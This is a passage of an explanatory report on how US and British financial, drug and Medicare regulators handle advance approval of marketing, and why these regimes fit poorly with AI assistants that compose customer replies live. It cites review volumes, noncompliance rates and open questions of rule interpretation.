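# Compliance assurance for live AI conversations in regulated industries

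## What does message-by-message review require?

Compliance assurance means showing that a firm deals with its customers as its industry's rules require. For advertisements, letters and sales scripts, firms have relied heavily on advance approval, in which a qualified person checks and signs off each communication before any customer receives it. Stockbrokers, drug companies and health insurers all use some version of this method. It requires a finished text, but in live generation an AI system composes each reply, in text or speech, during the conversation with the customer, so nobody can read the words in advance.

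Most businesses may advertise without prior approval and answer for misleading claims afterwards. Regulators require review first where a misleading claim would reach many people before anyone caught it, and where those people can't check it themselves, for example by rerunning a clinical trial or auditing a fund. Withdrawing a misleading advertisement also often does little for someone who has already locked up their savings or switched health plans.

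Official complaints about advertising follow this pattern. In a fact sheet, HHS, the US health department, blames consumer drug advertising since 1997 for confused patients, demand for unsuitable medicines and misspent public money. HHS issued the fact sheet to justify stricter rules, so it is better evidence of what regulators fear than of how much harm occurred. In health insurance, Georgetown CHIR's *How CMS Policies to Reverse Protections for Medicare Beneficiaries* describes misleading marketing and sales tactics that left some people enrolled in private plans without their knowledge.

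### Approval, filing and review

When people in these industries call an advertisement "approved", they may mean that an employee of the firm signed it, that the firm sent a copy to the regulator, or that the regulator's staff read it and raised no objection. One of these can happen without the others.

Approval is the firm's internal decision, usually recorded with a name and a date. Filing means sending the regulator a copy, which may happen before, on or after the day customers first see the material. Filing doesn't by itself delay publication. Review means the regulator's officials examine the material. They may do so weeks after publication, and in some regimes they can only recommend changes.

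Internal approval, filing with a regulator and a regulator's permission are separate requirements. An advertisement for a brokerage's ordinary share-dealing account needs a signature inside the firm, but generally needs no filing once the firm is past its first year. A leaflet for a prescription drug goes to the US regulator on the day it goes to the public, normally without the regulator having cleared it. A brochure for a private Medicare plan may need the government's permission, which can be granted without any official having read the brochure.

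### Broker-dealers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. The main text is FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, or Rule 2210 for short, which divides written communications, electronic ones included, into three categories according to who receives them:

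- A retail communication reaches, or is available to, more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days.
- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors in the same period.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutions, such as government bodies, large employee benefit plans and other brokerages.

"Retail investor" covers everyone who isn't an institution, whether or not they have an account with the firm. An email to 25 retail investors is correspondence, but it becomes a retail communication if the firm sends it to a 26th within the month.

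A principal (a registered supervisor with the right qualification) must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm then keeps a copy, along with the dates of first and last use, the principal's name, the date of approval, and the source of any chart or statistical table. An examiner who finds a bad advertisement two years later can use these records to see who approved it and when.

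Firms must supervise and review correspondence under FINRA's general supervision rules, but a principal does not have to approve every letter. For institutional communications, each firm writes its own procedures for review by a principal. If those procedures allow some material to go out unreviewed, the firm must also train its staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up. In July 2026, FINRA proposed a similar model for retail communications in *Communications with the Public* (2026), but the existing rule requires a principal to approve each one.

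That duty has exceptions. A principal need not approve a retail communication posted on an "online interactive electronic forum", or one that makes no financial or investment recommendation and doesn't otherwise promote the firm's products or services. The firm must still supervise both as it would correspondence. A firm may also reuse another firm's advertisement without new approval if nobody has materially altered it and FINRA has already told the other firm in writing that it appears consistent with FINRA's standards.

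Filing follows a separate timetable, and most of it happens after the public has seen the material. Firms must file at least 10 business days before first use in a few cases:

- A new member must do so for its first year, for anything it puts out in public media such as websites, television or newspapers.
- Any firm must do so for retail communications about security futures, and for fund advertisements containing performance rankings or comparisons that the fund's own side devised. It then has to hold the material back until it has made whatever changes FINRA specifies.
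- FINRA can impose early filing on a firm that has departed from the standards.

Firms must file a longer list of communications with FINRA within 10 business days *after* first use. The list includes advertisements for particular mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, public direct participation programmes (pooled investments whose tax consequences pass through to the investor), and certain structured products. FINRA can also demand any firm's written communications for a spot check.

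From 2023 to 2025, FINRA staff reviewed 4,501 retail communications that firms had filed before first use and 172,898 that firms had filed afterwards, so about 97 per cent of the reviews came after publication. For most retail communications, then, the principal is the only person who checks the text before customers see it. The filings came from 593 firms, with an average of 299 each but a median of eight, so a small number of heavy advertisers accounted for most of them. In 2025, staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after use, down from 38 in 2023. A firm that files on the last permitted day and waits the average time will get its review letter about five weeks after the advertisement first ran.

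Under the rule, a firm that has filed a template can update its statistics and add factual, non-predictive narrative about market events without refiling it. The exception does not cover new promotional wording.

The principal's review requires judgment. FINRA's guidance page, *Communications with the Public*, gives the purpose as fair and balanced communications that do not mislead investors. Under Rule 2210, a communication in any of the three categories must give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, treat risks and benefits in a balanced way, and suit its audience. It may not contain false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims, or omit a material fact if the omission, in context, would make the communication misleading.

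Checking for omissions takes the most work. An advertisement that reads "our income fund has paid out every month for ten years" could be true and still mislead if some of the payments were investors' own capital being returned. To catch that, a reviewer has to know where the fund's payments came from, because checking the sentence against a list of banned phrases won't reveal it.

Some standards are more mechanical, such as the rule that communications may not predict or project performance, or imply that past performance will recur. The rule has exceptions for certain analysis tools, hypothetical illustrations of mathematical principles, and properly supported price targets in research reports. It may also loosen. FINRA (2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, opened proceedings in May 2026 on whether to approve a change that would bring the treatment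 of projections closer to the rules for investment advisers.

In Britain, section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 bars unauthorised businesses from communicating a financial promotion unless an authorised firm has approved its content or an exemption applies. A financial promotion is an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity. Authorised firms may issue their own promotions but must meet the Financial Conduct Authority's standards, including that promotions be fair, clear and not misleading.

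### Prescription drugs

US drug companies approve promotional material in advance through a committee known as MLR, for medical, legal and regulatory. In *Time to Review Your Promotional Review*, Dankiewicz describes how marketing staff and their advertising agency draft a piece and attach a reference for each claim. The medical reviewer, usually someone with an advanced degree in medicine, pharmacy or science, checks the claims against the evidence and the labelling that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for the drug. The lawyer looks for breaches of federal and state law, including the rules on kickbacks and copyright. The regulatory reviewer deals with the FDA and checks the piece against its rules on promotion. A proofreader then confirms that the marketing team made the committee's changes, which can save a second round of review.

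Message-by-message review takes a lot of time from highly paid staff. Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, surveyed drug and device companies about their review of promotional material. Among medical reviewers who also had other duties, about 30 per cent spent ten hours a week or more on this work. Only 62 per cent of respondents said that their company gave formal training for it, and 69 per cent said that existing staff absorbed the extra load when a product launched. The percentages are rough, because the survey went to 556 companies and received 42 responses, and both authors work for a firm that sells promotional review. A separate survey, *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests*, found a similar lack of planning, with 11 of 15 responding companies having no benchmark for how many staff the medical review of promotional material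 needs.

The volume of material to review was a strain before live conversations were introduced. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the compliance consultant Virginia Foley complained at an industry conference in March 2026 of "drowning in ads and promotional advertising", with more channels, more localised and personalised versions, and flat regulatory budgets.

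Once the committee has signed off, the company publishes the material and files it with the FDA at the same time. Federal regulations require the company to submit a specimen with Form FDA 2253 when it first distributes a brochure or first publishes an advertisement. According to *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP), the agency does not require advance approval "except in rare instances", such as part of a compliance action. The office therefore sees many promotions at about the same time as the public does, and people may see unlawful ones before it can act, according to *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion*. If the office then finds a violation, it can send an untitled letter asking for correction or, in more serious cases, a warning letter.

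Companies must submit promotional material earlier for drugs under accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition on preliminary evidence of benefit. Before the FDA decides on the drug, the company must submit everything it plans to use in the first 120 days after approval, according to FDA's *Advertising & Promotional Labeling Questions and Answers*. After those 120 days, it must submit each new piece at least 30 days before use. The regulation for biological products, in eCFR's *Promotional materials*, has the same two stages. Both rules require companies to file and wait, but the end of the 30 days does not mean the FDA has approved the material.

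The statute printed in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* lets the FDA require submission of a television drug commercial 45 days before it airs. Under that section, the agency can mostly only recommend changes, though it can require a specific disclosure about a serious risk or the date of the drug's approval if the commercial would otherwise be false or misleading. Two senators urged the FDA to require advance submission of certain weight-loss drug advertisements before the 2025 Super Bowl, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FDA Pushes For Broader Powers* (2026). The agency later asked Congress for broader grounds to treat a drug as misbranded because of misleading consumer advertising.

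Companies can also voluntarily submit drafts to the FDA for advisory comments, and they often do so before launching a drug or airing a commercial. The FDA's target for commenting on the core materials of a product launch is 45 calendar days. FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* covers Form 2253 filings, compulsory early submissions and these voluntary requests under separate headings. These distinctions help correct the common belief that the FDA "approves" drug advertisements.

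In Britain, the Code of Practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry formally requires internal sign-off. A company may not issue promotional material until a suitably qualified signatory, normally a doctor or pharmacist, has certified its final form. Nobody may amend the material after that, so changing a sentence requires a new certificate. Of all these regimes, this one shows most plainly that advance approval applies to a fixed set of words.

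### Scripts for sales calls

Rule 2210's categories cover written communications, so a broker's unscripted phone call falls outside them. Other regulators have regulated sales calls through their scripts. The main example is US Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Many members are covered by Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run and sell, often by telephone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) oversees these plans.

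Under the federal rule as CustomsMobile reproduced it in February 2026, an insurer may not distribute marketing material or election forms (the forms on which people choose a plan) until CMS has approved them, CMS has accepted them under its File and Use procedure, or 45 days have passed since submission without a decision. In the last case, the rule deems the material approved, and the wait is only 10 days for material built on CMS's own models. File and Use is open only to types of material that CMS designates. FindLaw's copy of the companion rule for Medicare drug plans has the same structure.

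Under File and Use, the insurer certifies that the item meets all the standards, submits it, and may distribute it five days later, according to a memo to plans (CMS, 2022). CMS may read the item before or after that date. Only one of the three routes to lawful use therefore guarantees that a government reviewer has looked at the text. The other two rely on the insurer's own checks and the threat of later action.

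Scripts go through this system alongside printed matter. *Urgent Agent Action Required*, a notice from the insurance marketing company Senior Market Sales to agents for the 2022 selling season, listed telephone sales and enrolment scripts among the items to submit, along with flyers, postcards and links to web pages. The notice shows what that company required of its agents then, so it is weaker evidence than CMS's own list would be. A submitted script covers only what the agent plans to say, because the caller's questions can't be fixed in advance.

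CMS published its Medicare rule for 2027 coverage in April 2026, with marketing changes taking effect on October 1. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026), the rule reverses marketing and enrolment safeguards that date from 2023. The File and Use review procedure is older than those safeguards, since CMS was already applying it in October 2022.

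### One million conversations

All of these procedures depend on one review covering many readers. A reviewer spends an hour, or a committee spends a week, on a text that thousands or millions of people will then receive unchanged. Nobody expects the review to catch every error, and some do get through, but the effort is small relative to the number of people it protects. Live AI conversations produce a new text for each reader, so each review would protect only one person.

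If a brokerage's AI assistant held one million conversations a month and a reviewer needed ten minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 160 hours a month, so the firm would need about 1,040 reviewers who did nothing but read. Halving the reading time would still leave about 520. FINRA's staff reviewed an average of about 4,900 filings a month from 2023 to 2025 across all 593 firms, so this one assistant would produce about 200 times as many items. The ten minutes also don't include time to look up a fund's documents, consult a colleague or write down a decision, all of which a principal would do for an advertisement.

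Even with 1,040 people, the firm would only be reading transcripts after the conversations had ended. Advance approval would require a principal to read every reply before it was sent, so the customer would have to wait several times in each conversation.

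## How many errors does advance approval let through?

Any method that replaces advance approval will miss some violations, so it should be judged against how many approval itself misses. The best figures come from FINRA, whose staff review every communication that firms file and tell the firm by letter whether it meets the standards. FINRA published the results for three years of compulsory filings in its July 2026 notice proposing to change the approval rule (FINRA, 2026).

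| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filings before first use | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Of these, fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |
| All filings after first use | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |

A principal must approve each filing before the firm submits it, so a qualified person had already passed every noncompliant filing in the table, unless the firm broke the rule. The 24 per cent are therefore filings that the firms' own principals let through, although FINRA's staff then stopped some of them, such as fund rankings that needed changes.

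New firms sent in 29 per cent of the pre-use filings but 82 per cent of the noncompliant ones. Without them, the noncompliance rate falls from 24 per cent to 6 per cent (about 190 of 3,206 filings), which is lower than the rate for material filed after use. If new firms filed few fund rankings, nearly all of those 190 were fund rankings, and the other 1,900 or so pre-use filings had hardly any failures. FINRA doesn't say what those 1,900 were.

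New firms follow the same approval rule as old ones, so their 69 per cent failure rate suggests that a principal's signature alone is little guarantee of compliance. Inexperience is the obvious explanation, but the rate may also be high because new firms have to file everything they put out in public media, and a whole website gives a reviewer more to object to than a one-page fund advertisement. FINRA treats the high rate as a sign that its first-year reviews are useful.

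FINRA also sped up its reviews of material filed before use, from an average of 40 business days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The slowest quarter of these reviews each took at least 66 business days, or about three months, in 2023, and at least 22 in 2025. Speed matters most for material already in use, because a misleading advertisement can stay in front of the public until the firm hears from FINRA or notices the problem itself. FINRA gives a single noncompliance rate for each group over the whole period, so its data can't show whether staff found fewer problems as they sped up.

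### What FINRA counts as an error

FINRA calls a filing noncompliant if it is "not fully compliant", whether the breach is substantive or technical. An advertisement that hides the risk of losing money counts the same as one that leaves out a routine disclosure. Staff commonly raise substantive problems, including false or misleading language, inadequate risk warnings and the way a firm presents investment performance. But FINRA doesn't break the failures down by type or severity, so it's impossible to tell from its figures how many of the 17,300 could have cost an investor money.

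The reported rate also depends on how accurately FINRA's staff review filings. If they caught only half of the noncompliant filings and never objected to a compliant one, a reported rate of 10 per cent would mean a true rate of 20 per cent. If they caught 80 per cent but also objected to one in 20 compliant filings, the same reported rate would mean a true rate of about 7 per cent. FINRA doesn't publish an accuracy rate for its reviewers. Commenters have raised the issue of how consistent the reviews are with FINRA, which now asks firms whether they find the letters "useful, accurate and material".

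The 10 per cent is in effect a rate of disagreement between two qualified reviewers, where the principal said yes and the FINRA analyst said no. It leaves out cases where the principal said no and the analyst would have said yes, because FINRA never sees the drafts that principals reject. A better test would be to have several reviewers assess the same advertisements without knowing each other's answers.

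The results of such a test would need careful reading, because reviewers who pass most of what they see will often agree by chance. If two people each flagged 10 out of 100 advertisements at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them, passing 81 and flagging one. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. If the two reviewers agreed on 91 of the 100, their agreement would be halfway between the 82 expected by chance and a perfect 100, giving a kappa of 0.5. Agreement of 91 per cent is thus much less impressive than it sounds, and the same caution applies whenever a firm uses its reviewers' verdicts to grade an AI system.

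### What the FINRA figures leave out

The 10 per cent figure mostly describes fund advertising, much of it from a few heavy advertisers. Fund communications make up about 87 per cent of what firms must file after use, and FINRA left voluntary filings out of its figures. The filings are therefore not a random sample of what customers see. Ordinary advertisements for brokerage accounts might have fewer errors, because the product is simpler, or more, because the firm doesn't expect FINRA to read them.

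The sample of new firms also has gaps. Of the 339 firms that joined FINRA in the period, only 153 filed anything under the first-year requirement. FINRA doesn't say how many of the others had nothing to file and how many should have filed but didn't. About 60 per cent of those that filed waited at least 91 business days after joining. By then, more than a third of the year in which FINRA would check their advertising before the public saw it had passed.

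Each filing also counts once, however many people saw it, so the figures are hard to compare with a violation rate, the share of conversations that contain a violation. An AI system with a 10 per cent violation rate would commit violations in 100,000 of every million conversations. With a 10 per cent failure rate for advertisements, the share of customers who saw a noncompliant one could be very small or more than half, depending on which advertisements ran widely.

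The biggest gap in FINRA's figures is the lack of data on drafts. FINRA sees only what principals approved, so its figures exclude claims that principals struck out and claims that marketing staff never wrote because they expected a refusal. Suppose half of all drafts contained a breach and principals fixed four out of five of those. Ten per cent of the approved texts would still be noncompliant. The rate would also be 10 per cent if only 10 per cent of drafts contained a breach and principals caught none of them, so the published rate can't show whether approval prevents a great deal of harm or none. A firm could find out by keeping its drafts and having someone outside the approval process grade them alongside the final versions.

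In the kinds of advertising that FINRA requires firms to file, its staff found at least one fault in about one in ten approved communications. That rate is a rough benchmark for any method that replaces advance approval. A lower rate for an AI system would be an improvement only if the faults were no more serious and the reviewers were just as strict.

### British approvers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten authorised firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses in crowdfunding, corporate finance and buy-now-pay-later credit. It sampled promotions that each firm had approved since its authorisation. The news site Regulation Tomorrow (2026) dates the FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* to 27 May 2026.

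The strongest firms applied the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, from the start. Others approved advertisements with unsubstantiated claims, or let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professionals. Some relied on templates from third parties instead of doing proper checks. One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites are now closed to retail customers. The FCA doesn't say how many promotions it sampled or what share failed, so there is no British percentage to compare with FINRA's.

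Since February 2024, firms have needed the FCA's permission to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses outside their own group, and they must show they have the expertise and systems to do it. In response to a 2025 freedom-of-information request, the FCA said it had granted this permission to 92 firms and cancelled none. The ten firms in the review are about a ninth of these. The FCA doesn't explain how it picked them, so the other 82 may not have the same problems. But vetting the approvers in advance evidently didn't prevent poor approvals.

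These failures can be serious enough for public discipline. In July 2026 the FCA publicly censured Equity for Growth (Securities) for approving misleading promotions of mini-bonds, which are loans investors make directly to a company and usually can't sell on (Professional Adviser, *FCA censures failed mini-bond firm over misleading promotions*, 2026).

Some faults are hard to see in the document that an approver reads. According to the FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4*, one investment firm placed its risk warning in the part of a social media post that the platform cut off. An approver reading the full text could see the warning and pass the post, but customers would have to expand the post to see it. Text can also change after approval. The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) commends an approver that uses software to detect changes on its clients' websites,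 so it can check whether customers still see the version it approved.

The FCA also reports that authorised firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after it intervened, up from 10,008 in 2023. This count isn't an error rate. In the last quarter of 2024, the FCA reviewed 1,358 promotions and firms amended or withdrew 3,697. The second number can exceed the first because the FCA counts promotions across platforms and includes every case it closed in the quarter.

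A few large cases also affect the total. According to the FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q3*, one firm withdrew 6,792 promotions, about a third of the year's total, and many of them were old ones it took down as a precaution. Another 9,197 came from 46 claims management companies, which pursue compensation on customers' behalf.

The longer trend partly reflects how closely the regulator was looking. The count was under 600 in 2021 and rose more than 30-fold in three years, an increase that worse advertising alone is unlikely to explain. The FCA says new technology has helped it find substandard firms earlier and at scale.

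In one small exercise, the FCA did report how many promotions it checked. It looked at 54 promotions for motor finance claims from eight firms, found breaches at six of the firms, and had 29 promotions amended or withdrawn. The FCA chose a sector it was already worried about, so this figure doesn't represent financial advertising in general. The promotions were also authorised firms' own, and the FCA doesn't report what internal approval each one had received.

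### Prescription drugs

For drug advertising, the FDA's main metrics include no published equivalent of FINRA's rate. The agency doesn't commit to reading everything that companies file. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA reviewed "a small portion" of the consumer advertising it received and used informal criteria to choose which. Although the finding is old, the volume of material is still a problem.

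Two years later, *Prescription Drugs*, a report on the promotion of drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved, found much the same. The FDA said it received too much material to review every submission. Staff sorted the submissions by hand to choose which to examine. The agency had no system that consistently tracked what it had received and reviewed, so it would have struggled to calculate the share that staff read.

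The FDA now tracks how many submissions and individual items companies send in, how many reviews of core launch materials its staff finish within 45 days, and how quickly they acknowledge complaints. These measures of workload and speed don't include the share of all submitted items that someone reads or the share that breaks the rules.

Enforcement letters are a poor measure of how many errors advance approval lets through. The FDA's drug promotion office issued six in 2021, according to Pink Sheet's *Despite Few Actions On Rx Drug Promos, US FDA Increased Engagement* (2022). The article also says the office "reviewed" more than 130,000 items that year, which seems inconsistent with the earlier findings unless "reviewed" includes material that staff only received and logged. Six letters could mean that drug companies' review committees catch nearly everything, or that the FDA examines too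 little to notice what they miss. Layoffs at the office have since become a further constraint and will probably delay its reviews, according to a report carried in Citeline's *US FDA To Screen Rx Drug Launch Promos Prior To Initiating Review*.

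## How do current rules treat a conversation that AI writes live?

US and British financial regulators hold a firm responsible for what its AI system tells customers, just as if an employee had written it. They have been less clear about whether anyone must approve the text before it is sent. They wrote their approval rules for documents that exist before the customer sees them, and have not rewritten those rules for live generation.

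### Chatbots under FINRA's rules

In May 2024 FINRA updated its published questions and answers on Rule 2210 to confirm that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI generated them. AI-written messages must therefore be fair and balanced, and firms must supervise and keep records of them. The following month, FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), a notice to member firms, applied the same principle to AI that a firm buys from a vendor, including features built into software it already uses. FINRA told firms to evaluate these tools before deploying them, but it created no new requirements. It also offered to interpret its rules for firms that found them ambiguous.

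The other answer is about supervising chatbots. A chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on the "nature and number" of their recipients. FINRA gives no worked example. Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* suggests that an individual exchange with a retail investor is probably correspondence, while standard answers that go to more than 25 retail investors in a month are probably retail communications.

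On that reading, one short chat can fall under several rules. Suppose a customer of a brokerage asks its AI assistant three questions:

| The customer asks | The assistant sends | Likely category | Must a principal approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to trade shares? | A stored paragraph promoting the firm's low prices, which thousands of customers receive word for word | Retail communication | Yes |
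| How does an individual retirement account work? | A stored factual explanation, which thousands also receive | Retail communication that promotes nothing | No |
| I've inherited $40,000 and may need it in three years. Would your income fund suit me? | A new reply composed for this customer | Correspondence | No |

The reply about the inheritance could do this customer the most harm, and no one checks it before it is sent. If it amounts to a recommendation, the firm must also comply with Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's rule on how brokers advise retail customers, but that rule doesn't require a principal to approve the reply first.

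Current rules are less strict about individual letters because a mistake in one reaches only one customer. When AI writes replies live, a single flaw in the system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of them.

Answers are harder to classify when many people ask the same question and the AI words each reply slightly differently. Suppose 3,000 customers ask about trading costs in a month, and each gets a newly written paragraph claiming that the firm is among the cheapest. The firm could count these as 3,000 pieces of correspondence, since no two customers received the same text. FINRA could count them as one promotional claim that reached 3,000 people, which is the kind of claim advance approval is meant to catch. FINRA's answer about chatbots doesn't settle which count is correct.

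A firm could avoid advance approval by having an AI reword its stock answers if exact wording decides the category. If the substance decides it, a principal would have to approve a claim without seeing the sentences that will express it, and Rule 2210 has no procedure for that. The firm also cannot know in advance how many customers will receive a given reply. An AI might send 26 customers the same short answer, such as "Yes, the fund pays monthly", and on a literal count it would become a retail communication only when the 26th customer received it.

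### The exceptions

FINRA exempts retail communications that promote nothing from advance approval, and gives general market commentary and factual information about a retirement account as examples. If an assistant explains retirement accounts and then suggests opening one with the firm, it has promoted a service and the exception no longer applies. Somebody can check a stored answer for that suggestion once, but a generative system might include it in some conversations and not in others.

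The exception for an "online interactive electronic forum" covers posts such as social media status updates. An AI that replies publicly to comments on a brokerage's social media page would seem to qualify, so thousands of people could read its answer before a principal has approved it, if one ever does. A private chat window fits the exception less well, because nobody else can read the exchange or join in. Firms that use the exception for fund promotions have to consider the SEC's rules as well as FINRA's, since SEC staff have taken the position that firms should file some real-time forum content under the SEC's rules.

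For correspondence and messages under either exception, the firm needs written procedures that suit its size, business and customers and that identify complaints, instructions and anything involving customers' money or securities. A firm that doesn't review all its correspondence before use must train its staff in the procedures, document the training and check that they follow it. FINRA hasn't explained what replaces this training when the writer is software rather than an employee.

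The record-keeping rule has a similar gap. FINRA requires a firm to record the name of the person who prepared or distributed a retail communication if no principal approved it in advance. For an AI reply, the firm could presumably name whoever is in charge of the system, though that person may never have seen the message.

*GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, is more practical. It suggests that firms consider testing a system before using it, storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was running and when, and having people check outputs regularly. None of this is compulsory, and for chatbots the chapter still refers firms to the two answers from May 2024.

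A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The share that let it talk to customers may be smaller, because FINRA's report from the previous year said that firms were concentrating on internal work, most commonly summarising documents and extracting information. FINRA's July 2026 proposals to amend Rule 2210 also cover AI-generated content, according to GRIP's *FINRA proposes major amendments to Rule 2210*.

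### Britain's ban on approving a dialogue

In Britain, an authorised bank or broker can run its own AI assistant without another firm's approval, but an unauthorised company, such as a start-up raising money for property loans, normally needs an authorised firm to approve its promotions.

The FCA's *CONC 3.11 Not approving certain financial promotions* (2014) bars an authorised firm from approving a financial promotion that someone will make during "a personal visit, telephone conversation or other interactive dialogue". It applies to consumer credit, credit broking, some debt services and peer-to-peer lending to borrowers. The FCA's *COBS 4.10 Approving and confirming compliance of financial promotions* has the same ban for investments, in wording that dates from 2007. It also stops one authorised firm from confirming to another that such a promotion complies. Both bans were still in the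 FCA's Handbook in mid-2026.

It is uncertain whether an AI chat counts as an interactive dialogue. In its April 2025 guidance on which activities it regulates, *PERG 8.10 Types of financial promotion*, the FCA accepted that a phone call might come from "an intelligent machine which asks questions and responds to answers". In the FCA's view, such a call is not an interactive dialogue, and neither is a questionnaire or an electronic decision tree. But a human working from a script is in an interactive dialogue, because the customer can respond freely and nobody can determine the degree of interaction in advance.

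Generative AI fits the FCA's description of the human caller much better than its description of the machine. A decision tree contains a fixed set of questions and answers, so an approver could read them all given enough time. But a customer can ask a generative system anything, and it will compose an answer that nobody planned. If unpredictability makes a dialogue interactive, then a call from a generative AI is interactive.

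One argument against this is that the FCA also describes a conversation as two or more persons interacting with each other, and an AI isn't a person. A decision tree fails both this test and the unpredictability test, so the FCA doesn't have to choose between them in its guidance. Generative AI fails only the personhood test. Unpredictability seems the better test, because it also makes a conversation impossible to approve beforehand.

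Article 7 of *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005* (2005) divides promotions into real-time and non-real-time ones. Interactive dialogues are real-time, but letters, emails and publications are not. The FCA counts websites as publications, and it also treats chat-room messages and anything else that may exist in enduring form as non-real-time. A typed chat on a company's website, with a transcript the customer can save, therefore looks non-real-time.

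Some of the evidence points towards real-time. The Order lists three signs of a non-real-time communication:

- More than one recipient gets it in identical terms.
- The system normally keeps a record that the recipient can consult later.
- The system doesn't normally enable or require the recipient to respond immediately.

A live AI chat often meets only one of the tests for a non-real-time communication, which is that it leaves a record. The FCA says that a communication can be non-real-time without meeting every test, so failing the others doesn't settle how the chat is classified.

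Even a non-real-time chat might fall under the ban, which covers promotions made in an "interactive dialogue" and doesn't use the term "real-time". Under the FCA's own guidance, an interactive dialogue can take place by email or on a website and still count as non-real-time. Read literally, the ban would cover those dialogues too. A start-up's lawyer could argue that the FCA took its wording from the Order and presumably meant the ban to match it.

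If the ban does apply, the start-up can't get its AI's promotions approved. It would have to find an exemption, become authorised itself, or leave the conversation to an authorised firm.

If the ban doesn't apply, an authorised firm may give approval but will struggle to do what approval requires. Under COBS 4.10, it must confirm that the promotion complies before approving it, but the AI won't yet have written the sentences that customers will read. The firm must then monitor the promotion for as long as it is in use, and get the start-up to confirm in writing at least every three months that nothing material has changed. A promotion likely to reach retail customers must also show the approver's name and the date of approval.

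The approver could examine the AI's instructions and a batch of test conversations instead. That might be a sensible check, but it would assess the system, whereas the FCA's rule requires confirmation that a promotion complies. The rule also requires the person responsible to have expertise in the investment or service on offer, but not in AI.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of how firms use AI, but these examples add no new requirements, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA considers firms responsible for the AI services that third parties supply to them. It considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

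### What would a drug company file?

The FDA does not appear to have published guidance on AI assistants that promote prescription drugs. Its closest text is *Fulfilling Regulatory Requirements for Postmarketing Submissions of Interactive Promotional Media* (2014), which covers blogs, social networks, live podcasts and chat rooms but doesn't mention AI. The FDA still labelled it a draft, "Not for implementation", in April 2026.

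The FDA has been more active on related subjects. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports on an August 2026 discussion paper about generative AI in patient care. In October the FDA (2026) issued final guidance on apps that drug companies provide for use with their medicines. These can include symptom trackers, dose reminders and health coaching tools, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps*. The guidance sets out when companies must submit an app's content to the agency (Reuters, *US FDA issues guidance on apps used with prescription drugs*, 2026). A company with a coaching app that talks to patients would start with this guidance. For an assistant on a drug's promotional website, the closest guidance is the 2014 draft.

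In the draft, the FDA acknowledged that filing specimens with Form 2253 on first use is difficult for media that change in real time, and said it would not insist on immediate filing if companies did the following:

- When a site first appears, the company submits the whole site and marks the interactive parts.
- If anyone can visit the site, the company then sends a monthly list of its interactive sites, with addresses and dates but no screenshots.
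- If the site needs a password or subscription, the company sends the related content every month, including screenshots of the real-time messages.

The draft also makes a company responsible for what its employees and agents write on its behalf, but generally not for comments from independent users. By analogy, an AI assistant's answers to a patient would be the company's promotion, but the patient's questions would not.

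A company with an AI assistant on a public drug website could use the filing method by submitting the page, marking the chat window as interactive and sending a one-line update each month. That would follow the letter of the draft but defeat its purpose. Monthly lists are enough for a public blog because FDA staff can read the posts. With an AI assistant, they can start their own conversation but can't read other people's.

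Private chats are closer to the password-protected sites, for which the FDA wants the content itself. At one million conversations a month, the company would send 12 million transcripts a year, many containing details of people's illnesses. The FDA's drug promotion office counted about 130,000 items from the entire industry in 2021, so the company would send roughly 90 times as many for this one assistant.

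An official who reads a specimen of a leaflet knows what every patient read, because all copies are identical. If a company instead sent a few sample conversations as specimens, each would show only what one person was told.

The company could also give the FDA access to the assistant itself. The draft offers some support for this, since the agency prefers submissions that its staff can use as a member of the public would. Officials could then ask the assistant difficult questions, such as whether the drug is safe in pregnancy. The answers they received might still differ from those given to patients, particularly if the company had since changed the model.

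The most defensible package would probably include the marked-up page, the AI's instructions, the documents it draws on and a set of test conversations, with a new filing whenever the company changes the system. The draft lets companies use other methods that satisfy the law, but the FDA hasn't said whether it would accept this package.

### AI voices on the telephone

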